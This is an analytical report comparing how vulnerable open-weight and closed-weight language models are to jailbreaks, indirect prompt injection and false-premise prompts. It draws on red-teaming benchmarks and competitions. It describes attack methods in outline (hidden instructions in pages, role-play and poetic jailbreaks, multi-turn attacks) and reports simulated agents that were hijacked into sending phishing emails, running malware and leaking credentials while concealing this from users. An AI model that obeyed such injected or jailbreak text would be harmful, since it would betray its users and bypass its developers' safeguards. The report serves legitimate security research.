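# Whether open-weight release changes a model's vulnerability to misleading inputs

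## What the question asks

Companies that build large language models release them in two main ways. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, both Chinese, publish trained models as files that anyone can download and run. Anthropic keeps the files of its Claude models private and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface. OpenAI and Google do some of each. Some inputs lead either kind of model to act or answer against its instructions, its safety training or the facts. Researchers disagree about whether such inputs succeed more often against downloadable models, and about whether being downloadable has anything to do with it. The dispute continues partly because downloadable models were generally easier to manipulate in recent tests by Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

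### Weights, models and the systems around them

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts them, and they then determine how the model responds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tiered release of advanced models, explains that the weights hold what the model has learned. A language model takes in text and uses its weights to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

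An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask for slightly more: the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into fragments), a description of the model's architecture, and enough code to obtain the full set of probabilities for any input. A closed-weight model runs only on machines controlled by its developer or a licensed host. "Open source" describes software whose source code is public, and a model can be open-weight without being open source.

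Most people use a model as part of a larger system. A product such as ChatGPT may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's message), input filters, classifiers that check the output, web search, stored facts about the user, and sometimes more than one model. Michaelov and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot separate the model's effect on an answer from the effects of these other components. If ChatGPT declines a request, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter.

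Outer safeguards are what protect such a system, and some of them are not software that touches the conversation. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude. Anthropic could do this because all use of Claude passes through systems it oversees.

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can add its own filters, but it doesn't have to, and a researcher who runs only the downloaded files gets answers from the model alone. A test of ChatGPT in a browser against a model run this way therefore compares a whole system with one component. If the downloaded model does worse, the reason may be a filter in ChatGPT rather than a difference in the weights.

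### Three kinds of misleading input

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. For example, if a company has trained a homework tutor not to give finished answers, a pupil might ask it to play an absent-minded professor who mutters solutions aloud. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks because the attacker is the person using the model.

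In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. The target is usually an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, and the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a recipe from a page that contains a line, invisible to human readers, telling any AI system to finish with a rhyme about cheese. If the summary ends with the rhyme, the injection has worked. In practice, the hidden instruction may be to send the user's private data somewhere or to run malicious code, as *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes. NIST attributes the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model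 can mistake a sentence in a web page for a request from the user.

A false-premise prompt states or assumes something untrue. For example, a user might ask a model what year Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Sydney. Canberra is still the capital, so a model that supplies a year has been misled. These prompts don't have to come from an attacker, since people misremember things and ask about them in good faith.

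The user is the adversary in a jailbreak, the victim in an injection, and often merely mistaken in a false-premise prompt. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not train it to check a questioner's facts or to ignore instructions hidden in a recipe, so there is no reason to expect one answer about open-weight models to hold for all of these inputs. Removing a model's refusals, whether by retraining or by "abliteration", is a separate matter because it alters the model rather than misleading it, although CBS News mentions abliteration in the same sentence as jailbreaking.

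The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal. The rate depends heavily on which of the two is counted. In public attack challenges, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. If, purely for illustration, every attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 15 attempts at one target would get through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.028)^15, or about 35%. Models with low rates can still fail. In the competition that CAISI describes, with more than 250,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models, every model failed at least once. The comparison between open-weight and closed-weight models is therefore about how often they fail, or how much work it takes to make them fail.

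### Association and effect

"Are open-weight models easier to mislead?" can mean two things. It can be a question about association, which is whether existing models with public weights fail more often on average than those without. It can also be a question about effect, which is whether publishing a particular model's weights makes that model easier to mislead than it would have been if its developer had kept them private.

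Open-weight and closed-weight models can differ in average vulnerability even if publishing the weights has no effect. Suppose that attacks succeed 60% of the time against small models and 20% of the time against large ones, whether or not their weights are public. Suppose also that 80% of open-weight models are small, but only 20% of closed-weight models are. The average success rate is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52% for open-weight models and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28% for closed-weight models. Publication caused none of this 24-point gap. Size is a confounder in this example, meaning a factor that influences both whether weights are public and how robust the model is. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If only the most careful developers published their weights, the two averages might be equal even though publication made each released model more vulnerable.

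A firm choosing a model does not need to know why a model is weak, so the association is enough, though the scores of the models on its shortlist would be more useful. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter had this kind of buyer in mind when he said, as quoted by iAfrica, that anyone hosting an open-weight model wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in" by default. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or a legislature deciding whether to allow it, needs to know the effect of release, and an average over other companies' models may be very weak evidence of that effect.

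### How publication could make a difference

Releasing a model's weights does not change them. Given the same input and settings, the model assigns the same probabilities to possible answers after release as before. Individual answers can still differ because the software normally picks each word with some randomness.

The condition about input and settings needs some care because a model's behaviour can shift without new training. Michaelov and colleagues list hardware, software version, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, among the possible causes. Product options can matter more. Cisco, the network equipment company, tested xAI's closed-weight Grok 4.1 Fast with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The attacks succeeded 88% of the time, but switching on the model's reasoning mode cut that rate by roughly half, according to Help Net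 Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The weights behind a model's name can also change, because developers update closed services, sometimes without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

With that understood, the attack success rate depends on three things, and one can write it as

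success rate = average, over the inputs x that attackers try, of P(success | x, W, S)

where W is the weights and S is everything around them, from the system prompt and the sampling settings to the outer safeguards. Whether the weights are public does not appear in the formula. Publication can matter only by changing W, S or the inputs, and there are four routes by which it might: the developer trains differently in anticipation, outer safeguards are absent, attackers gain access, and defenders gain access.

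Training a model in anticipation of release changes its weights, W, before they are published, and this could make the model more or less vulnerable. In a study of open-weight models, Cisco found Meta's Llama highly susceptible to attacks over several turns. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* reports Cisco's explanation, that Meta had deliberately left outside developers to tailor the model's safety mechanisms to their own uses. This is plausible, but Cisco had no closed-weight Llama for comparison, so it could not show that Meta would have trained a private model more strictly. A developer might instead do more in advance, knowing that it cannot recall the files. It could remove harmful topics from the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites recent evidence that this protects open-weight models against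 misuse more robustly. Even a successful jailbreak would then extract less information on those topics. A test of the same weights before and after release would miss these effects, because the decision to publish would already have shaped the weights through training, which is here a mediator.

Open-weight release leaves the model itself no weaker, but the safeguards around it may be. Monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on control over access, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers cannot apply them universally once the weights are public. Hosts may add their own safeguards, but some do not. Whether this makes the model "easier to mislead" depends on whether the comparison is between models or between systems, and much of the disagreement comes from people who have not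 said which they mean. The loss also matters more for some inputs than for others, since a ban can stop a persistent jailbreaker but does not help an honest user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Releasing a model's weights may help attackers find better inputs, although the model's response to any given input stays the same. Attackers who hold the weights have white-box access, so they can inspect the model's internal computations as well as its answers. NIST describes search methods that use this access to find inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. Attackers can also test inputs on their own machines, where the developer can't see them. NIST adds that some attacks found on open-weight models also work on closed ones. If so, releasing one model can raise the success rate of attacks on a closed model, and a simple comparison of the two would then understate the effect of release.

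Defenders can study an open-weight model's internals just as attackers can. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research into a model's inner mechanisms is impossible on a closed model and sometimes possible on an open-weight one. Such research may find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. However, the repairs do not reach copies that people have already downloaded. They arrive in a later version, if users install it, or in filters that hosts choose to add, and they could most benefit a different model, perhaps a closed one. A test run soon after release would probably detect more of what attackers have gained than of what defenders have.

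Nothing in this list settles whether the net effect is large or small, or even which way it points.

### The main views

One view is that open-weight models are easier to mislead, and CBS News states this as fact for jailbreaks. A second is that the developer matters more than access to the weights. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), from Cisco, attributes much of the variation among open-weight models to "alignment strategies and lab priorities". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that two of four leading closed-weight systems withstood attack, while the other two were each broken for under $300. A third view is that releasing the weights itself favours attackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) judges that open-weight models present a larger attack surface and have less well-studied defences.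 More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued the opposite in a July letter quoted by CBS News, saying that openness lets people find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it seemed "at least as likely" that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop.

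## The case that open-weight models are easier to mislead

Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, have attacked open-weight and closed-weight models and compared the results. With some exceptions, the open-weight models did worse. One possible explanation is that making a model resist attack takes deliberate and expensive work, and developers that publish weights have tended to do less of it. The case rests on this association, so it can hold even if publishing the weights does not itself weaken a model.

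Most of the evidence concerns indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks. Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but that is closer to accepting false premises than to either type of attack.

### Injected instructions

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its indirect prompt injection benchmark uses attacks collected through public competitions, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Google's closed-weight Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.7%,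 according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

Allowing 15 attempts raises all of these scores, but it does not create the gap between them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's 94.3% within 15 attempts would mean about 17% per attempt, since 1 − (1 − 0.174)^15 ≈ 0.943. The figure would be about 7% for Kimi and 0.16% for Argon. These figures are rough because real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who has failed once against a hard scenario will probably fail again. By this estimate, a single attempt is over 100 times as likely to hijack Nemotron as Argon, whereas the published scores differ by a factor of 41.

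These four scores come from the two ends of the ranking. iAfrica describes the open-weight models as "generally more vulnerable", but neither press report gives the number of models of each kind that were compared. Gray Swan's overview page for the tracker gives totals for some other benchmarks, such as 54 models for chemical misuse, but does not split those by type either. Nemotron and Kimi scored so badly that they would greatly affect any average. For example, if the benchmark covered ten open-weight models and the other eight all scored 20%, these two would raise the average to about 32%.

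A score of 20% would not be unusual for a closed-weight model. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* quoted results from an injection benchmark that also allowed 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Closed-weight models can differ tenfold, and an open-weight model that scored 15% would have beaten two of these three. Kimi and Nemotron are far outside that range. The comparison is loose, since Gray Swan's December changelog refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark and the July figures may be on a different scale.

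Nemotron's weakness also showed up in Hazard Hunt, a live competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) tried to break 24 models. Gray Swan reports that they broke Nemotron in 11.4% of attempts, the highest rate, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3%, the lowest.

Gray Swan sells security testing and monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in people taking attacks seriously. In the press release announcing the tracker, Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over them. It also does private evaluations for AI labs, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, the maker of Nemotron. The injection benchmark is not one of those 12, and Nvidia's model came last on it, so this result gives no sign that the partnership helped Nvidia.

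Each of the 13 leading models in Gray Swan's earlier Indirect Prompt Injection Arena failed at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants attacked the models over three weeks for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the attacker could insert text at one point in the material it was reading. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which is more than most real attackers would know. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of this.

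The competition compared the models reasonably fairly. Participants saw the models under random aliases, so they could not single one out by reputation, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. That total includes attempts they never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 they did submit, 12.8% succeeded.

Rates for individual models ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the 13 models were open-weight: Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and Meta's SecAlign 70B. All four did worse than the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Dziemian and colleagues describe open-weight models as generally less robust. But all four did better than the closed-weight Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi's rate, for example, was 4.8%.

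Gemini's bad result comes partly from the choice of tasks. Attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots, and three of the four open-weight models never faced those scenarios because they cannot process images. Attackers succeeded 8.9% of the time when Gemini used other tools, so it would still have ranked last without the screenshot scenarios, but by a much smaller margin. Attackers found at least one successful attack in every scenario faced by Gemini and by DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, but in only 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5.

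After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and reran them on all 13, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before answering. The table gives the results they report for individual models.

| Model | Weights | Reused attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | open | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | closed | 51% |
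| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 | open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 2.5% |

These percentages are much higher than those from the competition because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model. The set also includes attacks that originally succeeded against the model under test, which raises the percentages for models that attackers broke often. This effect is limited because no model could contribute more than 9 attacks per scenario, about one in seven of the total.

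The two groups clearly overlap here. Amazon's and Google's closed-weight models score in the same range as the open-weight ones, and the closed-weight average is low mainly because of Anthropic, OpenAI and, in these reruns, xAI. A defender of the general claim could reply that the exceptions have not lasted. Gemini 3 Pro was much harder to mislead than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a year later Google's Gemini 4 models led the tracker, while Moonshot's newest model was still near the bottom. This is fair, but it compares results from different tests and uses one developer to represent each side.

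Another argument for the view, based on the reruns, is that weak models fall for simpler attacks. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that Gray Swan considered 95 of the attacks on Qwen safe to publish because they did not work on any closed-weight model. So even the weak closed-weight models resisted some attacks that Qwen fell for. Both kinds of model shared other flaws. One attack template worked on nine models with only small changes, and at least five of those must have been closed-weight, since the competition had only four open-weight models.

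The three testing organisations are not fully independent of one another. AISI helped to design the Arena's scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the methods of analysis. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote the paper. Their involvement seems unlikely to have favoured closed-weight models, because participants did not know which model they were attacking. Still, the Arena and the tracker should probably be treated as one line of evidence, because the same company runs both and collects attacks from the same community.

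A second line of evidence comes from CAISI's own tests, which in 2025 evaluated three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) alongside four American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio is hard to act on without the underlying rates, since 12% against 1% would call for different precautions from 96% against 8%. The result also concerns a single developer, so it is weak evidence about open-weight models as a group.

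CAISI's next results were less one-sided. In June 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI ran the model as an agent in a simulated workspace of synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of model, attack goal and place of insertion, it chose from 31 publicly available attacks the one that worked best on one set of cases, then measured how often that attack succeeded on another set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

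Public attacks are a fairly easy test because developers can train against them, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models in the evaluation, but fewer than the closed-weight American ones. This test covered only one attack goal and one insertion point, with five runs. CAISI also queried the American models through cloud services with system-level safeguards on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models could therefore come from the weights, the safeguards, or both.

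Open-weight models seem more vulnerable to injections on average. The difference appeared in two lines of testing, and open-weight models have the worst recent scores. But at least one open-weight model now resists public attacks completely, and some closed-weight models have done as badly as the typical open-weight model.

### Jailbreaks

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also produced the most striking jailbreak figures. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST's DeepSeek figure is one point below TechRepublic's range, but both accounts show a wide gap between the two groups.

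However, the evaluation did not compare open-weight with closed-weight models, because one of the four American models was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published. The other three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4, are closed-weight. NIST's summary pools the American models' results and gives no separate figure for gpt-oss. If gpt-oss was among the models behind TechRepublic's range, attackers succeeded against it at most 12% of the time, which would put it level with the closed-weight models and more than 80 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek. The evaluation would then be evidence against the claim that open-weight models are easier to mislead.

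CAISI chose the models to compare countries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". This explains why the groups are divided by nationality and not by whether the models' weights are open, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The conditions of the test are also unclear. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the developers' own services, so that the results would reflect the base systems. That is possible for DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but an outside tester would ordinarily have to use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a service. If CAISI did so, safeguards in the service may have helped the closed-weight models, though it is hard to tell how much. Such safeguards seem unlikely to account for all of an eighty-point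 gap, particularly if gpt-oss did well without them.

GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model complied with a low percentage of the requests either way, and its answers tended to contain less relevant detail with the jailbreaks than without them.

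The biological results were worse. With or without a jailbreak, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. In another test, CAISI gave it ten tasks that asked for working software exploits, without overtly malicious framing, and it never refused.

These last results are mostly evidence that GLM-5.2's developer did not train it to refuse certain dangerous questions, or did not train it thoroughly enough. A model that answers such a question without a jailbreak has not been tricked. A jailbreak benchmark score can combine missing refusals with successful tricks. If a model complies with 50% of requests when asked plainly and 60% with a jailbreak, the jailbreak has added only 10 points, but the headline figure is 60%. Similarly, DeepSeek's 94% is a compliance rate under a jailbreak and does not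 show how many of those requests the model would have answered anyway. The distinction makes little difference to someone worried about misuse, but it matters a great deal for the claim that open-weight models are easier to mislead.

The best-known number in this debate is AISI's figure that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. It appears in the written summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies (2025), who works on jailbreaks at AISI. In the talk itself, Davies measured security by how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across the many requests a harmful project would require. He called this "a pretty rough metric", but it has the advantage of measuring attackers' effort. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* also defines security by effort, treating a model as more secure if the best known attack on it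 requires more computation. If the factor of 15 refers to time, a job that takes five hours on a closed-weight system would take 20 minutes on an open-weight model.

The transcript does not contain the number 15, and Davies named no models when he compared types of access. He said there had been much less progress on safeguards where attackers can "directly manipulate the weights" and remove any guardrails, which is altering a model rather than misleading it. If the factor of 15 measures the same thing, it has little to do with whether open-weight models are easier to persuade to comply. If it measures only prompt-based attacks, the closed-weight systems probably had classifiers around them, so the figure would compare models plus classifiers with models alone. Either way, it is weak evidence that open-weight models are easier to mislead.

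Davies also compared the latest models from different providers in the talk. Some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference. Even if the factor of 15 is right, it is not much larger than this difference between companies.

### Less investment in resistance

If open-weight models are easier to mislead on average, the most plausible explanation in this literature is that resistance takes deliberate work by developers. The best evidence comes from Davies. His team broke one model in about 10 minutes using an attack they already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break a second model released six months later. He attributes such gains in resistance mainly to targeted work by companies, either on additional training or on separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, and only slightly to models becoming more capable.

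His comparison of topics supports the same conclusion. On one model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took his team about five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model's size and general intelligence can't explain the difference. The company had focused its effort on a narrow set of biological requests.

There are some signs that developers of closed-weight models put in more of this effort. Davies says that AISI worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, to find attacks and help fix them. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave its partner labs the complete attack data on their own models and the data on open-weight models, so that they could train defences. Outsiders got a much smaller public set of attacks on open-weight models. CAISI notes that Z.ai published capability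 results for GLM-5.2 but none for agent security or safeguards. Z.ai may have tested these privately, but the omission suggests that it did not expect customers to choose the model for its security.

Developers of open-weight models also get less information about attacks and have less reason to act on it. A company that serves its own model can see attacks in its logs, and news reports name the company when one succeeds. When a hospital downloads a model and an injected instruction makes the model leak the hospital's records, the developer may never hear about it, and people may well blame the hospital.

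Cisco attributes the differences among open-weight models to their developers' different priorities, which fits this too. According to ITPro, Cisco's attacks over several turns succeeded 92.78% of the time against Mistral Large-2 but 25.86% of the time against Google's Gemma 3-1B-IT, which Cisco described as heavily focused on alignment (training that makes a model act in line with human intentions). The study included no closed-weight models, so it cannot show that open-weight models are worse, but Google's result suggests that a developer can invest in resistance even for a model it intends to publish.

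Hardly anyone has measured investment directly, which weakens this explanation. No source here gives the budget, staff or training time that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Nvidia devoted to resisting attacks. People tend to infer low investment from poor results and then use it to explain those results, which is circular. Davies's evidence avoids this problem because he saw the work on some models at first hand, but his examples come from the companies he worked with. The explanation also leaves open whether a developer invests less *because* it plans to publish. A small company with little money might neglect security for one reason and publish its weights for another.

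Nvidia may soon provide a better test. The day Gray Swan launched its tracker, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the tools combine shared definitions of risk, evaluations, and further training aimed at weaknesses found in the evaluations. If Nvidia applies them to Nemotron and a later version with public weights scores far below 94.3% on the same injection benchmark, that would be good evidence that the current score reflects how Nvidia trained the model.

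## The case that the developer matters more than access to the weights

A company can train a model to resist attack whether or not it plans to publish the weights. If some companies do this well and others badly, the average difference between open-weight and closed-weight models may mostly reflect which companies are in each group. On this view, a buyer learns more from who developed a model than from whether its weights are public.

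The usual argument that the developer matters more is that closed-weight models differ from one another by more than the average gap between closed-weight and open-weight models. This is true but not enough, because men's heights also vary by much more than the average difference between men and women, and sex still affects height. Models from the same company would also have to score alike. The strongest evidence would be similar results from the open-weight and closed-weight models of companies that make both.

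### Differences within each group

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models comply with harmful requests written as poems. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene ending in one explicit instruction, and published only a harmless stand-in about baking a cake. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies, with no follow-up messages. Three open-weight models voted on whether each answer was unsafe, and people checked a sample of the votes and settled the unclear cases.

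The poems worked 62% of the time. Twelve of the 25 models have public weights, and their published scores average 76%, compared with 49% for the 13 closed-weight models. But the closed-weight models ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spread more than three times the gap between the averages.

With only 20 poems, a single extra success moves a model's score by five percentage points, so a second, larger experiment gives a better basis for comparing models. Bisconti and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse, taking the prompts from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The resulting poems succeeded an average of 54% of the time against open-weight models and 33% against closed-weight ones. Success rates against closed-weight models again varied widely, from under 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77% for Mistral's Magistral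 Medium.

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends less on access to the weights than on each company's safety work. They also state that the group averages show no systematic advantage for closed-weight models, but their own scores contradict this. Closed-weight models have an average advantage of 27 points, or 21 on the larger set, although many of them don't share it.

In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim based on many more kinds of attack. Their software automates 37 published jailbreak methods, and they ran most of these against 20 models. They describe closed-weight and open-weight models as comparably susceptible, but the only two models with average attack success rates below 30%, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are both closed-weight. Half of the models also faced attacks that used images, so the fairest comparison is on the 26 text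 attacks that all 20 models faced. On those, the average success rate was 56% against the 12 open-weight models and 39% against the eight closed-weight models. The closed-weight rates ranged from 11% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only DeepSeek's two models had higher rates than Gemini.

Wang and colleagues' claim looks stronger if one counts only the most effective text attack on each model. EvoSynth, an automated method that evolves new attacks by trial and error, succeeded every time against 18 of the 20 models, 99% of the time against GPT-5.2, and 74% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker with the skill and patience to use it would find little difference between open-weight and closed-weight models, or between developers other than Anthropic.

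Cisco has tested open-weight and closed-weight models in separate studies. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time against eight open-weight models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports a range of 7.89% to 88.30% for 15 closed-weight models. The ranges mostly overlap, but the average was 64% for the open-weight models and 28% for the closed-weight ones. Ten of the 15 closed-weight models did better than Google's Gemma 3 1B, the best open-weight model tested.

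These figures may not be comparable, mainly because Cisco may have counted different things in the two studies. It counted conversations in which the attacker achieved its goal in the open-weight study, but "attacks" in the closed-weight study, with about 4.8 of them per conversation. If these attacks were separate tries within one conversation, the closed-weight figures are much too low for the comparison. The median closed-weight model failed in 16% of attacks. With 4.8 independent tries, it would fail at least once in about 57% of conversations, close to the open-weight average.

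That reading is probably wrong. The open-weight study paired 96 malicious goals with five conversational strategies. Cisco's public leaderboard lists 96 goal categories and the same five strategies, and Conley and Chang say that most of their categories contain five attacks per model. So what they call an "attack" is most likely what the open-weight study calls a conversation, namely one strategy applied to one goal.

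The open-weight study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both to conduct the conversations and to score them, while Conley and Chang treat the labelling process as outside the scope of their report. The two studies were also published six months apart. Their protocols are similar enough to suggest that the closed-weight models did better on average, but too different to show by how much.

The widest spread among closed-weight agents comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* of November 2026. PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models. *FrontierBreach* takes realistic office tasks, adds attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's staff have seen in practice, and checks whether the attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or a ransomware infection. Of the 22 models tested, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had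 the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, and xAI's Grok 4.5, which Cisco lists as closed, had the highest, at 91.4%.

PromptArmor's leaderboard lists each model's country but not whether its weights are public. Six of the models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which generally publish their weights. These scored between 31.4% and 51.4% and averaged 43%. The nine models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are closed-weight and averaged 24%, or 15% without Grok 4.5. The table omits the other seven models, from Alibaba, Meta, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, because the leaderboard doesn't show which of them have public weights. Those seven scored between 15.2% and 72.9%.

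| Test | Open-weight: average (range) | Closed-weight: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Bisconti and colleagues, hand-written poems | 76% (50–95%) | 49% (0–100%) |
| Bisconti and colleagues, converted prompts | 54% (9–77%) | 33% (1–77%) |
| Wang and colleagues, shared text attacks | 56% (39–72%) | 39% (11–68%) |
| Cisco's two studies, several turns | 64% (26–93%) | 28% (8–88%) |
| PromptArmor, attacks on agents | 43% (31–51%) | 24% (2–91%) |

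In every row, open-weight models are easier to mislead on average, but the spread among closed-weight models is more than twice the gap between the open-weight and closed-weight averages. Someone who thinks the developer matters more can accept that difference and still argue that the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

### Whether models from one company resemble each other

A range depends only on its highest and lowest scores. Without Gemini 3 Pro and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, Cisco's closed-weight range would end at 43% instead of 88%. A better measure is the share of the variance in scores (the average squared distance from the mean) that each label accounts for.

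For the 1,200 converted prompts in the poetry study, whether a model's weights are public accounts for about 15% of the variance across the 25 models, while which company made it accounts for about 95%. For the 20 hand-written poems, the figures are 20% and 79%. Some of this advantage is automatic, because nine companies can fit the data more closely than two weight categories. If one sorted the models at random into groups of the same sizes, two groups would account for about 4% of the variance on average and nine groups for a third, which is still far below 95%.

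The comparison still somewhat favors the developer over access as an explanation. Six of the nine companies contributed only open-weight models or only closed ones, so knowing that a model is from DeepSeek, for example, also means knowing that its weights are public.

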